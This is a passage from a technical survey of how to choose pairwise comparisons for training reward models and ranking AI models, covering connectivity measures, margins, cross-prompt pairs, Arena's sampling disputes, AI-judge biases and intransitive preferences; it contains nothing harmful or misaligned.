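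probability of y under the best policy ∝ (probability of y under the reference) × exp(η theta(x, y)),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, and this factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

The offset matters when someone compares scores across prompts. A company might send every answer that scores below 2 to a human reviewer, or keep the top tenth of a mixed collection of coding and medical answers for further training. Either rule could select whole topics because of an arbitrary offset. Comparing two AI systems by their average scores is safe when both answer the same prompts, since the offsets cancel in the difference, but not when each answers a different set.

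A single comparison also gives little information about how much better one response to a prompt is than another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices don't show which preference is stronger. An AI system needs this information to weigh a safe, mediocre action against one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. In standard training, the reward model has to infer it by generalising between comparisons.

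ResponseRank adds information from signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. It ranks comparisons by speed within groups where speed is meaningful, such as comparisons made by the same judge, and trains the model to give larger reward gaps to the faster choices. In simulations with artificial response times, this matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. But because it ranks gaps against each other, a prompt's offset still cancels if both answers in each comparison share a prompt.

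### The connectivity degree

Algebraic connectivity is zero for almost any preference dataset, so it can't show which datasets are better. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a substitute that takes the shared scoring function into account. For a scoring function f, write Δf for the gap f(x, y) − f(x, y') between two answers to the same prompt. The connectivity degree, λ_conn, is the smallest value, over all pairs of functions f and g that the reward model could represent, of

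(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training comparisons) / (average over prompts of the variance of f − g across test answers).

The numerator measures how well the training comparisons can distinguish f from g. The denominator measures how much f and g disagree on the answers the reward model will later score. A small ratio means that two functions could fit the training data almost equally well and still rank the test answers differently. Because the variance is taken within each prompt, offsets drop out of both the numerator and the denominator.

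For a single prompt with n answers that each have their own score, f − g is just a list v of n numbers. We can take its entries to sum to zero. If the test answers are spread evenly, the top is v'Lv and the bottom is the sum of squares of v divided by n, so

λ_conn = n λ_2,

where λ_2 is the algebraic connectivity. For 100 items this is about 2 for a round robin, 1 for a star, 0.0016 for the barbell and 0.001 for the path.

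In a linear model, f and g differ only in their weights. Let Σ_P be the average of (u − u')(u − u')' over the training comparisons, where u and u' are the feature lists of the two answers. Let Σ_Q be the average of uu' over test answers, with each prompt's average feature list subtracted first. Then λ_conn is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2).

Suppose test answers vary equally and independently in accuracy and tone. If both answers in each training pair come from the same distribution as the test answers, λ_conn is 2. If instead each pair differs in only one feature, accuracy in 99% of pairs and tone in 1%, the eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02, and λ_conn falls to 0.02. The graph of answers is equally disconnected in both cases, but the reward model learns very little about tone from the second dataset.

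Σ_P resembles the information matrix of optimal design but lacks the factor p(1 − p), so it can be calculated before anyone has judged a pair.

### From connectivity to accuracy

Pukdee and colleagues use the connectivity degree to bound the error in the learned gaps. If all scores lie between −B and B and the reward model can represent the true scores, then with probability at least 1 − δ

average squared error in the gaps ≤ C / (λ_conn c_B) × [ R + M_B √(ln(2/δ) / m) ].

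C is a constant and M_B is the largest possible loss on one comparison. R measures how easily the class of scoring functions can fit random labels, so it is larger for more flexible models. The constant c_B is the smallest Fisher information that comparing two scores in the permitted range can give. It is 0.105 for B = 1 and 0.0025 for B = 3.

The proof links the test answers to the training loss. By the definition of λ_conn, the squared error in gaps between test answers is at most 2/λ_conn times the squared error on the training pairs. The logistic loss has curvature of at least c_B, so a large error on the training pairs would raise the expected loss. Standard learning theory limits how far the fitted model's expected loss can exceed the minimum, which therefore limits the error on the training pairs. The resulting bound on the squared error is more general than the one for separately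 scored items, but it falls like 1/√m rather than 1/m.

A reward model puts two answers in the right order whenever the error in the gap is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. For any threshold k, this gives

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − (average squared error) / k².

Suppose the average squared error is 0.01 and 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5. The accuracy is then at least 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.86. If the margins were five times smaller with the same error, the margin threshold would be 0.1 and the lower bound on accuracy would be negative, and therefore uninformative.

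This preference for large margins is compatible with the rule that near-ties are the most informative comparisons, because that rule is about Fisher information during training, while the margin matters when the reward model is tested. Ideally, the model would learn from a dataset of fairly even pairs and then be used to separate answers of clearly different quality.

The two needs conflict when both sets of pairs come from the same answers. Multiplying every score by a constant widens the margins but reduces c_B, and the guarantee depends on k² c_B. With the other terms fixed, this product is largest when the widest gap is about 2.4, a strength ratio of about 11. Comparisons were also most informative about a single shared feature at that ratio. Allowing for the growth of M_B lowers the best ratio to about 6. In either case, moderate gaps are better than near-ties or obvious mismatches.

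### Easy and hard negatives

Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on an artificial problem. They used 16 random vectors as both the prompts and the answers, and a small neural network gave each combination a true score between −1 and 1. They trained another network of the same design on simulated comparisons.

To test the effect of margin, they replaced each prompt's true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest gap as wide as possible. The network trained on the evenly spaced scores ordered more pairs correctly. Its advantage was greatest for the 10% of pairs that originally had the smallest gaps, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

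Next they kept the true scores fixed and varied the losing answers, or "negatives", drawing them with probability proportional to exp(α theta). The negatives are easy (mostly poor answers) when α is below zero and hard when it is above zero.

| α | Losing answers | Connectivity degree, relative to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | Almost all very poor | 0.8% |
| −4 | Mostly poor | 24% |
| −0.5 | Slightly poor | 100% |
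| 0 | Evenly spread | 83% |
| 4 | Mostly good | 12% |
| 16 | Almost all very good | 0.2% |

The peak is at −0.5 because the comparisons there cover the whole range of answer quality. To keep the true scores unchanged, the experiment has to draw winners with probability proportional to exp((α + 1) theta), so at α = −0.5 winners are skewed towards good answers exactly as much as losers are skewed towards poor ones. At −16 the winners are nearly as poor as the losers, and at 16 both are excellent. The "easy" condition therefore doesn't match the common practice of pairing a strong answer with a weak one, and its bad result is weak evidence about that practice.

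Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when connectivity was high, as expected from a worst-case measure. Low connectivity means the data can't distinguish at least one pair of scoring functions, and the true function may or may not be in that pair.

In another experiment, the researchers multiplied all the true scores by a constant and searched for the distribution of negatives with the highest connectivity. At every scale, the distribution they found had higher connectivity than evenly spread negatives, but it improved accuracy only when the scores were large. When the scores were small, every comparison was nearly random, and higher connectivity could not make up for that. A designer can't copy this method directly because the search uses the true scores.

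### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for real data. They took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and trained a linear reward model on each set, using embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on answers from UltraFeedback, with labels from a separate, existing reward model. Here they measured disagreement on the actual test pairs, so λ_conn would be exactly 1 if the training and test pairs had the same distribution.

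| Training data | Margin | Connectivity degree (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the highest connectivity and the smallest margin, and it beat the two datasets that had large margins but low connectivity. UltraFeedback had the largest margin and the best accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs both high connectivity and a large margin. They attribute the poor connectivity of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to a focus on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general instructions.

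The pattern is suggestive, but four datasets are too few to separate these two influences from the datasets' other differences, including who supplied the labels. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it was tested on prompts like its own. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite a lower margin and lower connectivity, though the difference could be due to chance.

The absolute values are also puzzling. UltraFeedback's training and test pairs should be similar, yet its degree is about 0.0009 rather than near 1. One likely reason is that 10,000 comparisons are too few to estimate the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with thousands of rows. The ranking of the datasets may still be informative, but a developer shouldn't treat any particular value as a pass mark. A low value for linear scoring functions can still serve as a warning, because a more flexible class that contains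 them includes more pairs f and g, so its connectivity can't be higher.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

One could also add the missing edges by asking judges whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. If every prompt already has one comparison between its two answers, joining 10,000 prompts into a single graph takes at least 9,999 of these cross-prompt comparisons, which nearly doubles the labelling. A shared scoring function should reduce the number needed, since similar prompts are likely to have similar offsets.

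Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason: they make the labels more reliable. Two answers from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so judges frequently pick the wrong one. If the scores of answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, judges under the Bradley-Terry model choose the better of two random answers 67.5% of the time. Comparing answers to different prompts raises this to 72.5% if the prompts' average scores vary by the same amount. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt comparisons never reduce the average share of correct labels when the scores for each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape.

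In this example, the wider gaps make more labels correct but lower the average Fisher information about the gap from 0.18 to 0.15. If a single shared feature determines the score, however, the wider gaps raise the information about its weight from 0.20 to 0.24, which helps a reward model that learns shared weights.

Sun and colleagues generated answers with six language models and trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt. Training on randomly paired answers to different prompts led to better picks than training on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

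To find out why, they scored ten answers per prompt and built two artificial datasets. When they paired the two middle answers, same-prompt training often produced a nearly useless reward model, and adding cross-prompt comparisons helped greatly. Cross-prompt comparisons made little difference when the best answer was paired with the worst. Random pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle pairs, which suggests that standard data collection is closer to the first case. It also suggests that developers who already have a rough reward model can use a cheaper remedy, which is to generate more answers per prompt and choose pairs whose scores are further apart.

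These results depend on the judge. Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model instead of people, and such a model can score any answer to any prompt on one scale. A person may have no sensible reply when asked whether a good poem is better than a correct tax calculation. If the judging model was trained on same-prompt comparisons, as reward models usually are, no human judgement fixed its offsets between prompts. Cross-prompt labels would then pass those offsets on to the new reward model. The test could not detect this, because it only involved choices among answers to the same prompt.

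In an appendix, Shen and colleagues discuss when people could compare answers to different prompts. Changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning should hardly affect which answers are good, so comparisons between near-identical prompts are reasonable. For distant prompts, the score may change too abruptly to learn much about one prompt from another, so human judges would need a more specific question, such as which answer better meets the needs of the person who asked.

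### Active reward modelling

Shen and colleagues go a step further and let the current reward model choose the comparisons. They treat the outputs of its last hidden layer as features, so that the final score is a linear function of them, and apply D-optimal design. Each round follows the same steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts with ten answers each.
2. Take 20,000 random pairs of these answers as candidates.
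3. Estimate the win probability and the feature difference for every candidate.
4. Select a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs that gives a large determinant of the information matrix.
5. Collect the labels and retrain the whole reward model.

There are too many possible batches to check every one and find the best. Shen and colleagues instead start from all 20,000 candidates and calculate how fast the determinant would fall as each pair loses weight. They keep the pairs with the largest effect. This takes one calculation per pair, but it can select near-duplicates because it ranks the pairs separately.

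They compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets with three language models, again using a reward model as the judge. D-optimal design, with or without the information from earlier rounds, performed best and varied least between runs. It beat the rule that ignores win probabilities and uses only feature differences, which is the idea behind Dope. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that switching once to a design based on early estimates could increase the error. Here the design changed after every batch, and smaller batches worked better. Frequent updates therefore seem to make estimated probabilities worth using.

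In Shen and colleagues' experiments, 500 prompts offered 22,500 possible comparisons when both responses in a pair had to answer the same prompt. Allowing different prompts raised this to about 25 million, counting each pair in both orders. In most cases the reward models then learned more from the same number of labels, whichever rule chose the pairs. The paper shows these gains as learning curves and doesn't give an overall percentage of labels saved.

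The rule that picks near-ties gained the most, probably because answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are often nearly identical. Comparing them therefore gives the reward model little information, but two equally good answers to different prompts can differ in many features.

### The policy as a sampling distribution

During online training, developers collect new comparisons while the language model is still changing, without drawing up a list of pairs. The sampling distribution over pairs depends on how likely each policy is to generate each answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that optimising a policy also changes future comparisons.

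If one policy generates both answers, every pair of answers it can produce has a positive probability, as in a round robin weighted towards its most likely answers. The connectivity degree is then at least 2 for test answers from the same policy, but it can be much lower for answers from another policy. Suppose the old policy almost always produced short answers and the new one has learned to produce long ones. The old comparisons contain little information about length, so the reward model is least reliable on the answers that training now favours. Drawing both answers from the new policy covers those longer answers, but if the policy has settled on one kind of answer, the two answers in each pair hardly differ.

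Wu and colleagues analyse a simple compromise in which the current policy writes one answer to each prompt and the fixed reference policy writes the other. After each label, the program refits the reward model by maximum likelihood and adopts the policy that would be best if the new scores were correct. Earlier methods with comparable theoretical guarantees added a bonus for uncertain answers or built a second policy to produce such answers. Wu and colleagues call their method greedy sampling because it leaves out this exploration.

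They prove that the regret, the total amount by which the successive policies fall short of the best one, grows only like log T over T comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million then increases the bound by half, whereas a bound that grows like √T would increase tenfold. In simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

Greedy sampling works because the penalty keeps every candidate policy close to the reference. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no candidate policy can make an answer more than exp(η) times as likely, or less than exp(−η) times as likely, as the reference does. Anything that a good policy might write therefore already turns up in the comparisons. The same limit yields a value for the connectivity degree. Since the reference policy writes one answer in every pair, the top of the ratio is at least the variance of f − g under the reference.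 The variance under any candidate policy is at most exp(η) times as large, so

λ_conn ≥ exp(−η).

For η = 1 this is 0.37, and greedy sampling covers the relevant answers well. For η = 10 it is 0.000045, and the regret bound is much weaker because it contains a factor of exp(η). So when developers let the policy move further from the reference, they can rely less on the reference to supply the right comparisons and have more reason to choose pairs deliberately.

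## How should pairs be chosen when AI systems are ranked or act as judges?

Ranking AI models is in some ways the reverse of training a reward model. There are at most a few hundred models to compare and sometimes millions of votes. The operator of the ranking has almost complete control over the sampling distribution Q, which determines how often each pair is compared. But the set of models and the voters' prompts change over time, and when an AI system is the judge, extra verdicts can repeat its mistakes instead of averaging them out.

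### How Arena pairs models

On Arena (formerly LMArena), a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, typically gives every public model the same chance of appearing, but lets new and leading models appear more often. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. Many of its early battles are against its own predecessor, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026).

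On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to a strength ratio of 10, so the stronger model wins about 91% of battles between the two. After 1,000 votes against opponents of similar and well-measured strength, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points. Two models 10 points apart need almost 10,000 votes each before the gap is twice its standard error. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* finds that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for the greatest effect, can change which model comes first.

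### The dispute over uneven sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited two million Arena battles involving 243 models. For each provider, the researchers found the model that appeared in the largest share of a single day's battles. Between January and March 2025, that share ranged from 3.3% for the start-up Reka to 34% for Google and OpenAI. Such differences affect how far readers can trust a rank, because a model with ten times as many votes has a standard error about a third as large. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals.

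Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this improves the experience for visitors. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, and gave 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues' published figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that release only their weights. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

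Collecting extra votes on the top-ranked models can be good design, because the gaps between them are small and readers care most about their order. The extra votes help most when they compare top models with each other. A comparison between a top model and one rated 400 points lower provides only a third as much information as a comparison between evenly matched models.

Arena also reweights the votes when it fits the scores, and says this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling rates it uses. Reweighting is needed only when the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly right, because the best-fitting scores then depend on how often each pair meets. But it doesn't make up for having few votes on some pairs. For example, if 90% of an AI model's battles are against one half of its opponents, giving both halves equal weight makes its average win rate as noisy as if it had 36% as many battles,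 spread evenly.

Singh and colleagues recommend a sampling rule that Arena's founders had proposed in 2024 but that the researchers did not see in use. If a pair has k votes so far and a single vote has variance V, the site picks the pair with probability proportional to

√(V/k) − √(V/(k + 1)).

One sampling rule chooses each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would shrink the standard error of that pair's win rate. It picks an evenly matched pair with 100 votes about eight times as often as one with 400. This keeps pairs from being neglected, but the rule treats each pair separately and ignores evidence from the two models' comparisons with shared opponents.

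The dispute also concerns providers that test several unreleased models and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the difference was noise, since both scores had margins of error of about 20 points. But a provider that can keep the higher-scoring copy still benefits from that noise. Arena estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. It now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release.

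### What happens when models retire

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had cut the sampling rates of 205 of the 243 models to nearly zero without notice, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones. They warn that these removals could split the comparison graph into disconnected pieces. In a simulation with seven models and 2,000 battles, a dense graph ranked the models correctly, while a graph with many pairs missing put four in the wrong place.

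The simulation shows the effect of a disconnected graph, but not that Arena's graph is disconnected. Retiring a model ends its battles but doesn't erase its past votes, so the graph stays connected as long as each new model is compared with at least one model already in it. A more realistic danger is that only a few models link the old generation to the new one.

The resistance formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a leaderboard always hosts the same number of equally strong models and compares every hosted pair equally often. At each turnover it replaces all but b of them, and it keeps a different b models each time. The variance of the estimated difference between two models that are t turnovers apart is then

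1 + t/b

times the variance for two models hosted together. With a single survivor per turnover, one turnover doubles the variance and ten turnovers multiply it by 11. With five survivors, the factors are 1.2 and 3. Keeping the same five models throughout holds the factor at 1.2 however many turnovers pass. In practice those five would fall ever further behind the newcomers, and their battles would become less informative, so an operator would have to replace them gradually.

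Changing prompts can distort a ranking even when the models are well linked by comparisons. Singh and colleagues report that the share of Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. They also simulated four models whose order depended on which of two types of task they were given. Halfway through, they shifted most of the battles from one type to the other. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking of all four. The retired model kept its results from the old tasks, which also influenced the scores of the models it had met.

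Arena promised in its reply to mark retired models, and it now keeps a public list of them, but the reply did not address the weak links. Arena may retire a model because, for example, the same series has a newer version or several other models are cheaper and better. The policy does not require any overlap between generations.

### Proximity sampling

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects its votes inside two consumer apps. Occasionally during a chat, the app shows the user answers from two or three models and asks which is best. By July 2025 the leaderboard had 501,003 usable comparisons among 49 models.

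A new model begins with placement matches, which work like binary insertion except that the newcomer plays several battles at each step. The search ends when the newcomer's win rate is near 50% or fewer than three models remain, which takes about five rounds with 49 models. A newcomer that beats the middle model 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of losing most of ten battles, so luck can send it the wrong way. Later battles can correct the mistake, since a misplaced model will win or lose far more often than its rating predicts.

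The program then switches to proximity sampling, which pairs two models only if their ratings are less than h points apart and favours pairs that have rarely been compared. If a model has too few neighbours within h points, the program adds the nearest models outside that range.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with ratings between 400 and 1,400, using budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons. The estimates were most accurate when the threshold h was about 150. With evenly spread ratings, the average Fisher information per comparison at that threshold is about 0.24, compared with 0.13 for random pairs. In a separate calculation with 10,000 comparisons, the best threshold reduced the total variance by 37%, equivalent to making about 59% more comparisons. This gain is smaller than the increase in information per comparison because distant models are linked through longer chains of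 comparisons.

A small h leaves the graph with too few links. If the 100 models are 10 points apart, h = 20 gives each model one neighbour on either side. The graph is then a path, which needs the most comparisons of the shapes discussed earlier. With h = 150, each model has 14 neighbours on either side. This is more than √n (10 for 100 models), the level at which Chen found distant items nearly as easy to compare as neighbours.

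The best threshold was higher on real data. Wang and colleagues replayed 1,093,875 Arena votes on 129 models, using the first 20% to set initial ratings and then selecting from the rest in date order. Their method did worse than Arena's own pairing when the threshold h was small, but matched or beat it from about h = 250. It reached an error of 3.07 points with 66% of the votes, while Arena's pairing needed 75% to reach 3.00, a saving of about an eighth. The reference ratings came from the same votes, so any method's error shrinks towards zero as it uses more of them. The replay was also limited to recorded battles, which did not include every pair of close neighbours.

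Proximity sampling alone does not guarantee a connected graph, although Wang and colleagues write that it does. Suppose six leading models are within h points of each other but more than h points above the rest, so that each has five neighbours in range. If five neighbours count as enough, the program will pair the leaders only with each other. Placement matches and the random battles from the platform's first weeks provide some links between the leaders and the rest, and an operator could reserve a small share of battles for distant pairs to guarantee such links.

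### How few pairs are enough?

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested sparse graphs in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They had 18 AI judges compare 45 models, which form 990 pairs. They then kept a random connected part of the graph, spread the same total number of comparisons over the pairs in that part, and measured how well the resulting scores correlated with those from the full design.

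| Share of pairs kept | Number of pairs | Correlation with the full design |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 44 | 0.613 |
| 8.9% | 88 | 0.835 |
| 13.3% | 132 | 0.877 |
| 26.7% | 264 | 0.927 |
| 35.6% | 352 | 0.868 |
| 44.4% | 440 | 0.884 |

With 44 pairs the graph is a spanning tree, so only one route connects any two models, and errors accumulate along it. Doubling the number of pairs gives each model about four partners, and most of the loss disappears. By the earlier calculation, a random graph with four partners per item needs about 1.5 times as many comparisons as a round robin. Beyond about 130 pairs the correlation shows no clear trend, so the differences there are probably noise.

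### Letting the prompt decide

Two models may be evenly matched on programming questions while one of them nearly always wins on poetry. A labelling policy can take this into account by choosing the pair of models separately for each prompt. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive the policy that minimises the sum of the variances of the models' scores within a budget. For a given prompt, the probability of asking a judge about a pair is proportional to

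√(variance of the verdict × influence² / cost).

A pair's influence measures how much the final scores change when its win probability changes. If experts charge four times as much to judge a pair, the policy selects it half as often. The policy also sets a minimum probability for every pair, because the method weights each verdict by 1 divided by the pair's probability of selection, and a very small probability would produce an enormous weight.

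Which pairs the policy favours depends on what the scores mean. If a model's score is its average win rate against all the others, every pair has the same influence, and the policy samples an even match 2.3 times as often as a pair in which one model wins 95% of the time. Frauen and colleagues also consider scores that fit the log odds of all pairs by least squares, with equal weight on every pair. Near certainty, a small change in win probability greatly changes the log odds, so lopsided pairs have much more influence. The policy then samples the 95% pair 2.3 times as often as the even match, which is the opposite of the usual advice to favour near-ties. That advice relies on the Bradley-Terry model to infer the win probabilities of lopsided pairs from those of close ones, an assumption Frauen and colleagues avoid.

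The policy needs estimated win probabilities to choose pairs, and these can come from old votes or an AI judge. Frauen and colleagues compared the policy with random labelling on synthetic data, with a budget of 2,000. The policy's mean squared error was 8% lower for average win rates, 4% lower for log-odds scores and 15% lower for scores based on Rank Centrality. The confidence intervals overlapped in all three cases, so choosing pairs by prompt has yet to show a clear benefit.

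### Cheap verdicts and shared errors

An AI judge makes dense graphs affordable. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) have a judge compare all pairs of models on every prompt, then discard prompts that produce too many cyclic verdicts. With 20 models and 500 prompts, one round of comparisons takes 95,000 verdicts. Many evaluations still save money by using a star graph, which compares each model only with one fixed reference model, but Huang and colleagues warn that the ranking may depend heavily on the choice of reference.

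*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) measures this dependence. A middling reference works best, which agrees with the rule that lopsided comparisons carry little information. The star put about 98% of model pairs in the same order as the judge's full round robin with Gemma 3 27B as the reference, and 95% with GPT-4.1 Mini.

Agreement with people was much lower, with the same two stars putting only 76% and 77% of pairs in the same order as Arena's human voters. The star that came closer to the judge's full ranking was slightly further from the human one. Completing the graph would therefore bring the ranking closer to the judge's but leave most of the disagreement with people.

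More verdicts from one judge cannot remove this disagreement, because the judge's errors are not independent. If any two verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, then 100 verdicts carry as much information as 4.8 independent ones, and no number of verdicts can carry as much as more than five. New prompts help with errors that are specific to one question. But if the judge favors long answers in general, a long-winded model will benefit on every prompt, and adding prompts will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong score.

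Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Xu and colleagues allow for differences in reliability by giving each judge k a number γ_k, so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k(theta_i − theta_j))).

A judge with γ near zero answers almost at random. In a pool of eight judges, estimates of γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. For two models whose scores differ by 0.5, the sharpest judge would prefer the better one 85% of the time and the weakest 51%. For near-ties, the information in a verdict grows with the square of γ, so the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of pair. Fitting γ raised the rank correlation with the full-data scores from 0.83 to 0.92, although those scores came from the same kind of model. When the total number of comparisons was small, spreading them over more judges could make the ranking worse.

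A high γ shows that a judge's verdicts fit the common ranking, but that ranking may be wrong. If most of the judges favor long answers, the fitted ranking will too, and the judges with the strongest length bias may look the most reliable. Xu and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent given the scores and γ, and leave shared biases to future work. They recommend using judges from several model families. A sample of human verdicts on the same pairs would show how much bias remains.

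Evaluators often have AI judges label old battles instead of arranging new ones, which leaves any gaps in the original comparison graph unfilled. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), each judge labelled about 25,000 Arena battles among 55 models, so each model appeared about 910 times on average. The researchers balanced the sample as far as they could, but could not include pairs that Arena had never matched.

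According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 it launched AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models as judges, based on millions of its users' preferences. AutoEvals can score a model before people have voted on it. But the scores depend on which qualities past voters preferred, so they are least certain for a model whose answers differ from everything in those votes.

### Which answer comes first

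AI judges can also favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Frauen and colleagues represent this with a term b, so that the probability that the first answer wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−(theta_first − theta_second + b))).

With b = 1, the first of two equal answers wins 73% of the time. If an evaluator always put the same model first, that model would appear 174 Arena points better than an equal rival.

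The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders. The log odds are then theta_i − theta_j + b in one order and theta_i − theta_j − b in the other, so their average is the true difference. Averaging the win rates instead understates the true difference. If the true difference is 1 and b is 2, the better answer wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.45. An evaluator should therefore average the log odds or include b when fitting the scores.

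Balancing the order removes the bias, but each comparison still carries less information when the judge strongly prefers one position. With b = 2, a comparison between two equally good answers carries an information of 0.105 instead of 0.25, so it takes 2.4 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

It is not always necessary to judge every pair in both orders. If each item has an even number of partners, the designer can arrange the pairs so that every item comes first in exactly half of its comparisons. The position effects then roughly cancel in the fitted scores, provided the items are similar in strength and every pair has the same number of comparisons. The designer can use the saved comparisons for new pairs.

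### Asking an AI system what it prefers

Some researchers use comparisons to study an AI system's own preferences, so they don't count its disagreement with people as an error. Effects of order and wording still count as errors, because they are not preferences between the items.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from 500 short descriptions, and fitted scores with a version of the Thurstone model. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers selected a subset adaptively. They also presented each pair in both orders. If a model picks the first option both times, the two answers cancel and the pair counts as a tie. The scores therefore cannot distinguish indifference from a habit of picking the first option.

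The painting study by Zhao and colleagues suggests a simpler design, in which 50 items are all compared with each other and each remaining item is compared with ten of those 50. For 500 outcomes, this would take 5,725 pairs, or 4.6% of all possible pairs. The model doesn't need to be refitted between questions, so a researcher could send them all at once.

Repeating a question is often less useful with an AI system than with a crowd. A language model may give the same answer nearly every time, even when it has only a slight preference. If it picks the same outcome 30 times out of 30, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap between the two outcomes, based on those answers alone, is infinite. Comparing each outcome with more of the other outcomes gives better evidence of its place on the scale, because its wins change to losses as the other outcomes get stronger.

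## What is learned when preferences do not fit a single set of scores?

Most of the results so far assume that one set of scores determines every win probability. Under that assumption, the estimate converges to the true scores with any connected design, and the sampling distribution Q affects how quickly it does so. If no set of scores fits, Q also determines which scores the estimate converges to. Two laboratories with the same judges and unlimited data can then get different rankings because they compared different pairs.

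### What the fit minimises

Pukdee and colleagues work out what maximum likelihood does in this case. Leaving out the prompts, the average training loss with unlimited data equals

constant + sum over pairs of Q_ij D(p_ij, q_ij),

where p_ij is the true probability that i beats j and q_ij is the probability that the fitted scores imply. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

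D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. If some set of scores reproduces every p_ij, those scores make every term zero, and the weights Q_ij don't matter. If no set does, some terms stay positive, and the total is smallest when the large errors fall on rarely compared pairs.

More data does not remove these errors. Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no scores fitted them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the learned scores and the best-fitting scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the win probabilities fell only from 0.102 to 0.066, compared with a fall from 0.069 to 0.028 for the unaltered probabilities.

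Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the model fits exactly. Suppose a process generates winning answers with probabilities p₊ and, independently, losing answers with probabilities p₋. Answer y then appears as the winner over y' with probability p₊(y)p₋(y'), and as the loser with probability p₊(y')p₋(y). Dividing the first by the second shows that the odds of y beating y' are the ratio of their strengths, where the strength of y is p₊(y)/p₋(y). Independence fails if, for example, someone writes each winning answer by editing the losing one, and they treat such data as a warning sign.

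### A cycle with three possible winners

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. If judges compare the three pairs equally often, every item wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair.

Now suppose 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and 10% between C and A. In 1,000 comparisons, A wins 360 of 450 against B and 20 of 100 against C, or 380 in total. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C give A the same expected total, with 300 wins against B and 80 against C. They also match the totals for B and C, so they are the maximum-likelihood estimate. They imply that A beats C with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.2.

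| Share of A–B and of B–C | Share of C–A | Fitted strengths of A, B and C | Predicted probability that A beats C (truth: 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% each | 33.3% | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
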